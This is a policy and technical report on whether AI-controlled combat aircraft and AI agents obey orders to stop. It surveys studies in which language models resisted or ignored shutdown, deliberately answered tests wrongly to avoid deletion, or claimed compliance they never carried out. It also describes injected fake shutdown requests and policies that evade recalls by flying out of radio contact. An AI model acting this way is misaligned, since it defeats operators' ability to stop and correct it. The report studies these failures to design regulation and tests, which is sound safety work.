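If a hand-written override can reliably take control, the survival term doesn't affect the handover itself, but it can still greatly affect where the aircraft is when the handover happens.

Suppose a recalled aircraft has a 30 per cent risk of being lost if an enemy is close behind it and a 2 per cent risk otherwise. Under one policy, the aircraft has an enemy close behind it 10 per cent of the time, and under another, 40 per cent. If recalls come at random, the average risk per recall is 4.8 per cent for the first aircraft and 13.2 per cent for the second, although both turn for home at once every time. For a $30 million aircraft, that difference is an expected loss of about $2.5 million per recall. A commander who knew this might hesitate to recall the second aircraft, much as the driver in the earlier self-driving example hesitated to brake with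 a car close behind him.

A loss penalty usually discourages dangerous positions, which can make the override more useful. But the penalty reflects only the dangers that occur in training. If nobody recalls the aircraft in the simulator, the policy may learn to escape danger by winning, and training gives it no incentive to keep a safe route home. Adding forced recalls to training would teach the policy about the dangers of being recalled, but with some algorithms it would also teach the policy to avoid recalls.

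Part of the answer is for the run-time assurance software to treat the aircraft's ability to return home as one of its limits. The software could continually calculate how much fuel the return flight needs and stop the policy from flying any farther out once only that amount and a reserve remained. This approach suits fuel and terrain, which the software can predict fairly well, but it can't account for an enemy fighter that the sensors have not detected, which may close a route that looked safe a minute earlier.

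The override also has to receive the order. On the X-62A, the safety pilot sits in the same aircraft as the switch. A CCA's commander relies on a radio link, and a policy that flies the aircraft behind a ridge can block that link without disobeying any order. Onboard limits still work without the link, but they don't update the aircraft when the commander changes the mission. A lost-link rule that sends the aircraft home would cover that case, though jamming could trigger it.

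## What trained agents have done when told to stop

PHANG-MAN, Greco's F-16s and the StarCraft teams fought every battle until a win, a loss or the time limit, and nobody ordered them to stop partway. On the X-62A, the crew took the controls from the agent instead of ordering it to break off. The records of these agents are therefore no evidence of whether they would obey an order to stop.

The closest evidence comes from two other kinds of system. Small neural networks that learn simple games by trial and error are built much like combat agents, and researchers have studied how they behave in situations their training didn't cover. Language models that do programming and office tasks are built very differently from combat agents, but researchers have told them to stop tens of thousands of times.

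### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

A trained agent in an unfamiliar situation may act incompetently, like the gridworld agents that ran into lava after the bridge moved by one square. It may also keep its skills but use them for something the designer did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Testers would easily notice an aircraft that flew erratically after a recall, but they could mistake one that kept fighting well for an aircraft whose radio had failed.

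*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one arcade-style game, an agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running right had earned the same reward in training as running to the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

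A recall could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every recall in training arrives after the aircraft has fired its last missile. A policy that learned to go home when its missiles are gone would then earn as much reward as one that learned to go home when ordered. It would pass any test built from the same scenarios, but would keep fighting if recalled with two missiles left.

In another of these experiments, an agent in a maze earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Survival plays roughly the same role for a combat aircraft as keys did in the maze, because the aircraft has to survive to score kills. A policy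 trained where survival nearly always led to more kills might learn to protect the aircraft even when that gained nothing, and even with no survival term in its reward. This extrapolates from a maze game, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent without a survival term will do nothing to avoid its own loss.

A developer can't reliably check for this by reading the value estimates that many algorithms learn alongside the policy. In the coin game, the estimates were highest next to the wall where the coin had usually been. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it each of the 114 times it reached it.

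The agent went for the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the share of such cases matters. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of training fights contain a recall that separates the right rule from the wrong one, a policy that follows the wrong rule loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may well end with that policy. If 90 per cent of fights in service contain such a recall, and mishandling one loses half the possible return, the same policy could fall more than 0.45 short of the best possible score.

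Their remedy is to train against an adversary that keeps choosing the situations in which the policy has the highest regret:

regret = best possible return in the situation − the policy's return

A policy that comes close to minimising its worst regret provably also comes close to the best return in service, as long as training can reach the situations that matter. In grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea went wrong less often than training on random scenarios, though they did not always succeed. For a combat agent, the adversary would seek out the recalls that the policy handles worst. But the method measures regret against the reward as written. In the earlier example, delaying a recall gained 1.55 points. If no penalty for delay outweighed that gain, the adversary would train the aircraft to delay more consistently.

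### Goals that outlast their training

A newer and larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found that agents behave quite consistently in situations their training did not cover. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. They tested each agent with pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never encountered. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but by giving each object a single score, the researchers could predict with about 90 per cent accuracy which of a pair an agent would reach more often.

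The agent kept its preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features irrelevant to the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about anything new. Changing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

If combat agents behave similarly, a developer who removes a finished agent's penalty for losing the aircraft and trains it a little longer might find that it flies much as before. The penalty could still have mattered, because its effects could persist after it is removed. A sound comparison needs an agent that never trained with the penalty. An agent that learns to fight first and to accept recalls later may likewise keep habits from the first stage.

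It is hard to predict which feature an agent will rely on. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

None of these maze experiments included an order to stop. DeepMind's gridworld experiment is closer to a test of one. The robot learned to disable its off-switch, and its reward had no survival term.

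### Language models told to stop

A language model, trained first on a huge amount of text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks, can work as an agent when software lets it run commands and edit files. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave such agents tasks in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Davaripour (2026) recounts in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* that some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish their work. According to *SurvAIval*, stronger instructions to allow the shutdown made interference rarer in most models but did not eliminate it.

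In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop when told to. They took recordings of agents partway through programming work, inserted a shutdown request, and observed what each of seven models did next. The requests ranged from a bare instruction to stop to news of an emergency elsewhere. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

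Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply about 2 per cent of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in every setting. The wording of the order also mattered. In recorded sessions with real developers, Qwen disobeyed 6.1 per cent of requests overall but 18.2 per cent of bare instructions to stop.

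On the two sets of benchmark tasks, when the model disobeyed an order to stop, it usually issued the next command in its task without stating a refusal. Anyone watching only for explicit objections would have missed most of the failures.

The timing of the order to stop had no consistent effect on disobedience. On bug-fixing tasks, disobedience rose from 0.3 per cent when the order came at the start of the recording to 1.2 per cent when it came at the end, where the agents more often described the work as nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, disobedience peaked for orders around the middle and fell for later ones.

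*SurvAIval* reports much more resistance. It tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated person gave the model a decision about itself, such as whether to carry out its own shutdown or give up access to a system. The models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 conversations, including those where a model protested and then complied. In about 18 per cent of all conversations, the model resisted and the step the person needed did not happen.

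Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It resisted in 64 per cent of its conversations in *SurvAIval*, the highest rate of any model, but disobeyed at most 1.1 per cent of the requests on any set of tasks when Biyani and colleagues let it check the signature. The operator had already made the decision in their tests, whereas the person in *SurvAIval* leaves it to the model and then stops replying, often after the scenario has given the model several reasons to stay on. This probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks and the scoring also differed.

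A recall is an order, so the lower figures better indicate how a language model would treat one. The higher figures are relevant if the commander delegates the decision, for instance with the looser recall order that means "leave when you safely can".

### Ordered through poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models in a simulated grid world where an agent dies when its energy runs out. They told each agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and crossed poison in the other, where the instructions warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

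On the safe route, seven models complied every time and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. With poison in the way, compliance fell to 33 per cent for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials in each version.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models put survival ahead of the task of reaching the treasure, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had little reason to enter the poison. The three models that always complied advanced about 7 squares through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure.

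This was also an order to advance. A loss penalty affects such an order differently from a recall along a safe route, which Masumori and Ikegami did not test. Their results also depended heavily on how they described the situation. In a separate test with two starving agents, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in 17 per cent when the researchers added one sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game.

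### Unfinished work, unclear orders or self-preservation

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why language models resist orders to stop: a drive to finish the task, ambiguous instructions, and a learned tendency to protect themselves. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, such as completing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task had a permitted route and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. The table lists some of the results alongside those from *SurvAIval*. The rows count different kinds of misbehaviour, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

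| Study | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The permitted route stops working | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The rule against the shortcut becomes vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A critical task also threatens the agent's existence | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| *SurvAIval* | Other people or systems can cover the agent's work | 24% | 16% |
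| *SurvAIval* | The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 24% | 12% |
| *SurvAIval* | The memory to be deleted holds a clinic's only notes | 10% | 54% |
| *SurvAIval* | A high test score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% | 24% |

Both studies provide evidence of a drive to finish. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the permitted route had by far the largest effect, and most of the models that broke a rule had tried the permitted route first. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut rule-breaking from 13 of 18 runs to 4. The clinic's notes show that concern for other people can have a similar effect.

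Ambiguity explains part of the disobedience. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of the resistance in an early shutdown experiment to unclear instructions. An agent told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may have no way to determine which instruction takes priority. Doubt about who sent the order also matters. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, disobedience on command-line tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Fable 5. But with the check in place, 61 per cent of the disobedient responses in the developer sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine.

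*SurvAIval* offers the best evidence that some models also protect themselves. In the last row of the table, the models took a short knowledge test and deliberately answered wrongly far more often when a good score would lead to their replacement and deletion. When the models faced restriction instead of deletion, resistance that they justified by their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of conversations, while resistance that they justified by the task stayed at 12 per cent. When others could cover the work, resistance justified by the task roughly halved and resistance justified by the models' own fate did not change. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but the two kinds of resistance probably would not have responded so differently if they had a single cause.

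*Instrumental Choices* found no such effect from threatening the agent's existence. One likely reason is that several of its tasks, such as covering a budget shortfall, were not about the agent, whereas every scenario in *SurvAIval* was. The models also differed. Lowering the stakes cut blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

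### From text to aircraft

PHANG-MAN's inputs could not have indicated that someone planned to delete or replace it, so the experiments in which a model reads about such plans provide very little evidence about this kind of policy. The survival term in its reward concerns being shot down, which it can learn to predict from the geometry of the fight.

The findings on unfinished work fit the earlier reward calculations, in which an agent that stops loses the reward it was about to earn. They only weakly confirm those calculations, because the language models had learned from different data and for different purposes. Goal misgeneralisation is the more direct warning, since the maze agents, like most of the combat agents, learned one narrow task by trial and error in a simulator. A policy trained this way might misunderstand an order to stop, even if it has no incentive to avoid stopping.

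Accidents with AI systems also suggest that resistance is not the usual obstacle to stopping them. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the incidents that caused physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. A combat policy with no input for a recall order also lacks those means.

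A language model that assigned tasks to a group of aircraft would raise different concerns, because it would bring habits from its earlier training that the loss penalty in the flight policies' reward did not shape. Deleting that penalty would not make the language model any readier to pass on a recall. Good results for either the flight policies or the language model would be no evidence about the other. Further training in combat simulations might not remove the model's earlier habits, if what Brown and Young found in small networks also applies to large ones.

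Some current models obey at the rate a buyer might demand. The example specification given earlier required compliance in 99 out of 100 trials, and Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 complied at least that often in every setting when they could verify the order. Those trials measured a single written response in programming work, but an aircraft would also have to carry out the order in time and under fire.

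Separate software should authenticate the orders sent to a planner, as it should those sent to a flight policy. Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, and gave the models no signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests. Qwen stopped for none, but it was also the model most likely to ignore real orders on the same set of tasks.

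Making the recall take effect without the planner's cooperation would also help. In *SurvAIval*, models blocked a step in 24 per cent of conversations when they had to carry it out themselves, and in 16 per cent when it would happen unless they intervened. They objected somewhat more often in the second case, but fewer than half of those that resisted prevented the step. A recall sent directly to each aircraft's hand-written task selector would give the planner even less chance to block it.

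## What military rules require of a stop function

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It covers armed systems from design to use in combat. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can pick and attack targets without an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has picked. Its rules on stopping apply to both kinds.

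### Stopping under Directive 3000.09

The directive requires the operator's interface to provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The requirement covers functions as well as whole systems, so an operator might switch off an aircraft's weapons and leave it flying. The directive doesn't limit how long a function may take to stop or specify what the aircraft should do next.

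Even without an order to stop, a weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. When the radio link is down, it can only end the engagement, even if the enemy is close behind. Hand-written software could enforce this rule with a timer and a geofence. If the learned policy had to estimate whether it could finish in time, a reward for kills would favour optimistic estimates.

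In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, and the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Under the one called "Governable", engineers must build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read literally, this covers only a system that has already misbehaved, whereas the separate duty to provide deactivation procedures has no such condition. A recall because of a ceasefire falls outside the principle, since the aircraft may be working exactly as intended.

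Neither the duties nor the principle distinguishes between the four stop orders. The table matches each order with the closest provision.

| Order | Closest provision in the directive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Procedures to deactivate functions | Whether the aircraft must come home, and how soon |
| Abort | Operators can end engagements, in weapons designed for supervision | Autonomous weapons without supervision |
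| Hold | Limits on time and area | Whether the aircraft must stay in place under fire |
| Deactivate | Procedures to deactivate functions | What counts as a safe state in flight |

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials check that the deactivation procedures exist. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review, so a CCA whose commander picked every target would skip it even if a learned policy did all the flying. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes one such system, Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though operators use it only with a human making the final decision. Sorting weapons this way makes sense if the concern is whom they attack, but it works less well for recalls,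 where the risk depends on what is flying the aircraft.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The duty to provide deactivation procedures would remain, but the three officials would no longer have to check them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

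### Testing, and testing again

The directive requires weapons to go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". That phrase is broad enough to cover a policy that has learned to fly behind a ridge where orders can't reach it. But testers would have to think to look for this, because the directive gives no examples and doesn't connect emergent behaviour with stop orders.

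Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change requires new tests to confirm that "critical safety features" still work. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would trigger them. The directive doesn't define a critical safety feature. For example, suppose a developer retrains the fighting policy and leaves the hand-written recall switch alone. A tester who counts only the switch as the safety feature will find that it still works, even though the weapon may now spend more time with an enemy close behind it, which makes each recall more dangerous.

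A more technical provision comes closer to testing obedience. The directive requires extra tests for every new or revised "operating state", and it may require a retest of the whole system if the "state transition matrix" changes. This matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another, such as from fighting to flying home when recalled. Retraining that slowed this move from five seconds to nine would show up as a change only if engineers had recorded how long each move takes, and not just whether it is possible.

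Before a weapon enters service, the department also requires tests to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If an aircraft ignored recalls, the obvious repair would be more training. But Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training after a second stage, so a quick repair may leave part of the problem in place, and engineers should check for it when they retest the aircraft.

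Finally, the military service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes that call for more testing, to maintain confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and "resist interference by unauthorized parties". The second aim covers whether an aircraft keeps refusing forged recalls, but neither aim mentions whether it keeps accepting genuine ones. Shooting at something after a recall might well count as an unintended engagement. Abandoning a hold to save itself, or staying in the area for another minute without firing, probably would not.

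### An update that is overdue

This may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and a search of news coverage up to 2 December found no report of a new version. The secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they may hear of one before the public does.

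The memorandum indicates some of what the new version should contain, because the update has to be consistent with its general policy. Military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a good override could provide on its own. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which concerns the trained policy. An agent that gains 1.55 points by delaying a recall is poorly steered if prompt obedience is one of the objectives. But the memorandum leaves the choice of objectives open, and the same agent is steered fairly well if they are kills and surviving aircraft.

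It is stricter about who may hold the switch. Departments must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier of CCA software could not keep its own remote off-switch, and it could not retrain the policy after the acceptance tests without telling the government and getting its approval. This protects the buyer, whose evidence applies only to one version of the software.

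### The Senate's proposals

Two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, want to write much of the directive into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would require that human operators keep a means to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended or illegal behavior". This adds illegal behaviour to the ethical principle, and a future secretary would find it harder to drop a requirement set by statute. Like the principle, the requirement applies only when a system misbehaves, so a recall for a ceasefire would again depend on a different clause.

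That clause is in the bill's section on testing. It would require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to ensure that operators have a "clear ability" to activate and deactivate functions, whereas the directive requires clear procedures. The difference could matter because a recall with a clear written procedure can still fail in combat, and testers can check an ability only by trying it.

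The bill is weaker than the directive in other places. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that protect drones from attack, from the senior review but still requires deactivation procedures for them. The bill would exempt these weapons from all its requirements. Their operators can by definition already intervene, so the practical loss may be small. Another exemption is harder to defend because it would cover weapons that no human continuously monitors. It would apply if the secretary finds such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days. The bill would then not require the weapon to accept deactivation.

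Each approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant", but the bill doesn't define similarity. Two policies with the same network, sensors and aircraft could differ only in their loss penalty. In the earlier example, doubling that penalty made an aircraft that had obeyed promptly start delaying. Testers might catch this under the bill's separate requirement to test changes, if they treated prompt obedience as a safety feature.

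The Senate Armed Services Committee built most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act, finished on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's version would require methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that let a human take manual control. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A log of when each order arrived and when the aircraft began to comply would be more useful for investigating a late recall.

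The committee added an incident repository, which is not in the Coons–Reed bill and would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be valuable for stop orders, because when a recall takes nine seconds, the aircraft usually still gets home safely and nobody investigates the delay. The repository would work only if units reported such cases, and they are more likely to do so if a nine-second response is a failure under the specification.

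The House committee's draft would leave more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang judged over the summer that the Senate language might not become law, and in early December Congress was still working on the defence act.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang. Under the directive, the office evaluates the programmes it oversees, and the services do much of the testing themselves. The Senate texts would make the office's director answerable for every covered system, including any the office does not oversee now. With more systems and a third of the money, the office would probably have to rely on tests run by the services or the suppliers. Suppliers have little reason to look for conditions in which their own aircraft is slow to respond to orders.

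### Deactivation in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), which records provisional consensus as of 18 December 2025, says states should ensure these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, switch off or neutralise themselves.

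The "and/or" means that a state could satisfy the provision with a self-destruct device and no way for an operator to call the weapon off. Self-destruction is also the stop order that a loss penalty most discourages the agent from accepting. The effect depends on what triggers the device. If it fires when the weapon leaves a permitted area, and the simulator models this, the penalty teaches the agent to stay inside. If it fires on a radio command, the penalty encourages the agent to lose contact. With a timer, losing contact would not prevent self-destruction.

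The draft also says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop an aircraft from learning in service to ignore a boundary. It doesn't apply to a habit the policy acquired in the simulator before delivery, when nearly all the agents described so far did their learning. Another provision calls for testing, with realistic simulations, so that commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do. The draft doesn't define "timely", and it has no equivalent of the European Union's civilian rule that a stopped system must end up in a safe state.

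The wording may have changed since. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft dated 5 June 2026, and a United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It made no commitment to binding rules, so the deactivation language is not binding for now. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any one state could have blocked a stronger text.

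### A switch that works and a policy that works against it

None of these texts requires evidence that a trained policy does not work against the stop function. A rule may not need to, because a requirement on results would cover every cause of failure. Under the example specification given earlier, a buyer can reject an aircraft that turns for home too late or too rarely without knowing whether the cause is a survival term, a reward for kills or a bad radio.

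But the texts don't set a requirement on results either. They require a means of stopping the system and realistic tests of the weapon as a whole. The Coons–Reed bill comes closest to combining these requirements because it makes deactivation part of the test director's job, but it doesn't oblige a tester to recall an aircraft that is one hit from a kill, or to order a hold under fire. A supplier could demonstrate the recall button on a quiet transit flight and dogfighting on another day, then reasonably argue that it had met both requirements. A policy that regularly flew out of radio range, or into positions from which a recall is dangerous, could pass both demonstrations.

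A buyer who wants more can find some support in the existing rules. The "Traceable" ethical principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of how developers built an AI system, with "auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". A programme office could cite it when asking a supplier for the reward function, the size of the loss penalty and the way stop orders appeared in training. The supplier might answer that "appropriate" doesn't extend to trade secrets. The office would be safer putting the request in the contract before choosing a supplier, along with the deadline for each stop order and the conditions in which it applies.

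## How acceptance tests could detect resistance

A contract can set a deadline for obeying each stop order, but testers must then check whether the aircraft meets it during a fight. American test officials have published extensive advice on testing military AI, but they wrote most of it for other kinds of systems.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* governs operational tests, which check whether a system works in realistic conditions. As issued on 9 December 2024, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, the method used to train nearly all the combat agents described so far. The department plans to update the manual once test procedures for such systems mature.

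The Department of Defense has two guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers reinforcement learning briefly and leaves a fuller discussion to a later edition. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without a human at the controls. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that the service's AI testing relied largely on ad hoc procedures.

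The five-step programme below takes its general methods from these documents. Its specific tests for stop orders, and any advice below without a named source, are proposals with no official standing.

| Step | Existing guidance | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the training | Contract for access to models and training methods | List everything in training that changes what an order is worth |
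| Simulate in pairs | Assess the means of disengaging or deactivating the system | Run each fight with and without the order |
| Retrain copies | Expect repeated training to produce different models | Vary only the loss penalty |
| Inspect value estimates | Record the system's internal decisions | Compare estimates with the order present and absent |
| Search, then fly | Search simulations for failures and confirm a few live | Search for the longest avoidable delay |

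### Auditing the reward and the training

The Department of Defense calls it a key task of developmental testing to detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways that its designers did not intend. The StarCraft units that kept their enemies alive to go on damaging them are an example. For stop orders, an auditor would need to know:

- the size of every survival term, and of every penalty for distance, elapsed time or leaving the map
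- how the learning algorithm treats each way an episode can end, including a landing and a takeover by other software
- how often stop orders occurred in training, when they came, and what else was usually true at the time
- which earlier rewards the agent trained on

With these figures and the rates of kills and losses in simulated fights, the auditor can estimate what the agent gains or loses by obeying each order. The auditor should record these estimates before the trials start. A typical prediction might be that the aircraft will leave promptly when the way home is clear and late when an enemy is close behind. If the trials show that pattern, the reward is a much more credible explanation than one the testers thought of afterwards.

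The Department of Defense describes the reward function as the natural measure of how well a reinforcement-learning model performs, because any better measure would also make a better reward. This advice could mislead testers. In the earlier recall example, the aircraft that lingered scored higher than the one that left at once, so this measure would rank the disobedient aircraft first. The developer may well need to change the reward, but testers will discover that only if they score obedience separately.

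An audit requires access from suppliers, and the Department of Defense warns testers of autonomous systems that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them. In its manual, the department tells test organisations to seek contract terms covering the developer's computing environment, training data, trained models and training methods. That list would suit a combat agent, although the manual excludes reinforcement learning. For such agents, the department notes that information about how a developer arrived at the objective "would need to be a negotiated contract provision". It also suggests inviting bids at several levels of access, so that a programme can weigh each price against the testing saved. The Air Force could still do this for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because three software suppliers remain in the competition.

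Even without this access, a buyer could run the paired simulations and search for failures, since both need only the finished software, a good simulator and a way to send orders. Retraining copies requires the supplier's training software, and comparing value estimates requires a network that the supplier may otherwise discard before delivery.

### The same fight with and without the order

In a paired trial, the tester pauses a simulated fight, copies it, and runs both copies with the same random numbers. The agent receives the order to stop in only one copy, so any difference between the two flights is due to the order.

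The trials should cover all four stop orders, each in a version where obeying is safe and one where it is dangerous.

| Order | Safe version | Dangerous version | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The way home is clear | An enemy is close behind | Late turn, further shots, return to the fight |
| Abort | The target cannot shoot back | The target is about to fire | Weapon released after the order, second attack without permission |
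| Hold | The orbit is out of missile range | The orbit is under fire | Early departure, drift to the far edge, unauthorised shots |
| Deactivate | The aircraft has landed | The aircraft must ditch or destroy itself | Continued flight, restart |

The copy without the order shows whether the aircraft would have turned for home anyway. Suppose testers run 1,000 pairs and the recalled aircraft turns for home in time in 990 of them, which meets a 99 per cent requirement. In 800 of the pairs, the aircraft without the order also turns for home within the deadline, perhaps because it was about to break off, as PHANG-MAN tended to do at close range. The figure a commander needs is the obedience rate in the other 200 pairs, where following the order requires a change of plan. The recalled aircraft obeys in 190 of those, or 95 per cent.

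Testers can also vary the conditions around the order. The Department of Defense recommends metamorphic testing, a method for cases in which nobody can specify the one correct output. The tester instead specifies how the output should change, if at all, when an input changes. A recall order should change the aircraft's heading, but whether the aircraft obeys should not depend on the number of missiles it has left, the strength of the radio signal or the opponent's remaining health. This would expose a policy that had learned to return to base when its missiles ran out rather than when it was ordered to.

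For each trial, the tester should record whether the aircraft obeyed, how long it took and how fully it complied. The tester could also use the signal faults that Hobbs and colleagues analysed to score a response as missing, wrong, mistimed, too long or too short. If an aircraft ordered to hold for 30 seconds leaves the orbit after 20, its response is too short, but a scorer who checked only whether it entered the orbit would pass it.

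Testers should score the aircraft from its flight path and weapons log, regardless of what it reports about itself. In *SurvAIval*, 43 per cent of the cases in which language models acted to preserve themselves looked like compliance in the conversation, but the action log showed that the model had never taken the step it promised or claimed. A combat aircraft could likewise display "returning to base" on the commander's screen while another part of its software kept it fighting.

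### Counting the orders that never arrive

Testers could easily miss a policy that avoids orders by drifting out of radio contact, because they might discard trials in which the order failed to arrive. Suppose a commander sends 1,000 recalls, terrain blocks 80 of them, and the aircraft obeys 915 of the 920 it receives. That is 99.5 per cent of the orders received but only 91.5 per cent of those sent. Both figures belong in the test report, along with how often the aircraft was out of contact in fights where nobody tried to recall it.

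A ridge that blocks an aircraft's radio link can also block missiles, so the aircraft may have good reason to fly behind it. If the policy can observe the strength of the link, testers can move the simulated transmitter without moving the terrain or the enemy. An aircraft that is hiding from missiles should stay where it is. If it instead moves to where the terrain now blocks the radio signal, the policy is responding to the link.

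Some policies may have simply learned to favor positions behind ridges, because orders rarely reached them there in training. Moving the transmitter would not reveal this preference, so the developer would have to train another copy in a simulator where radio signals pass through ridges, then compare how much time the two copies spend behind them.

### Other reasons for a late turn

An aircraft that turns later than the specification allows fails the trial, whatever the cause. The cause still matters because a faulty radio and a badly designed reward need different repairs.

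Perception is the easiest cause to check. The tester records the order's progress through the radio, the authentication software, the task selector and the policy's inputs to see whether and where it gets lost. The tester can also feed the order directly into the policy. If the policy's commands are identical to those in the copy without the order, its network is not using the input.

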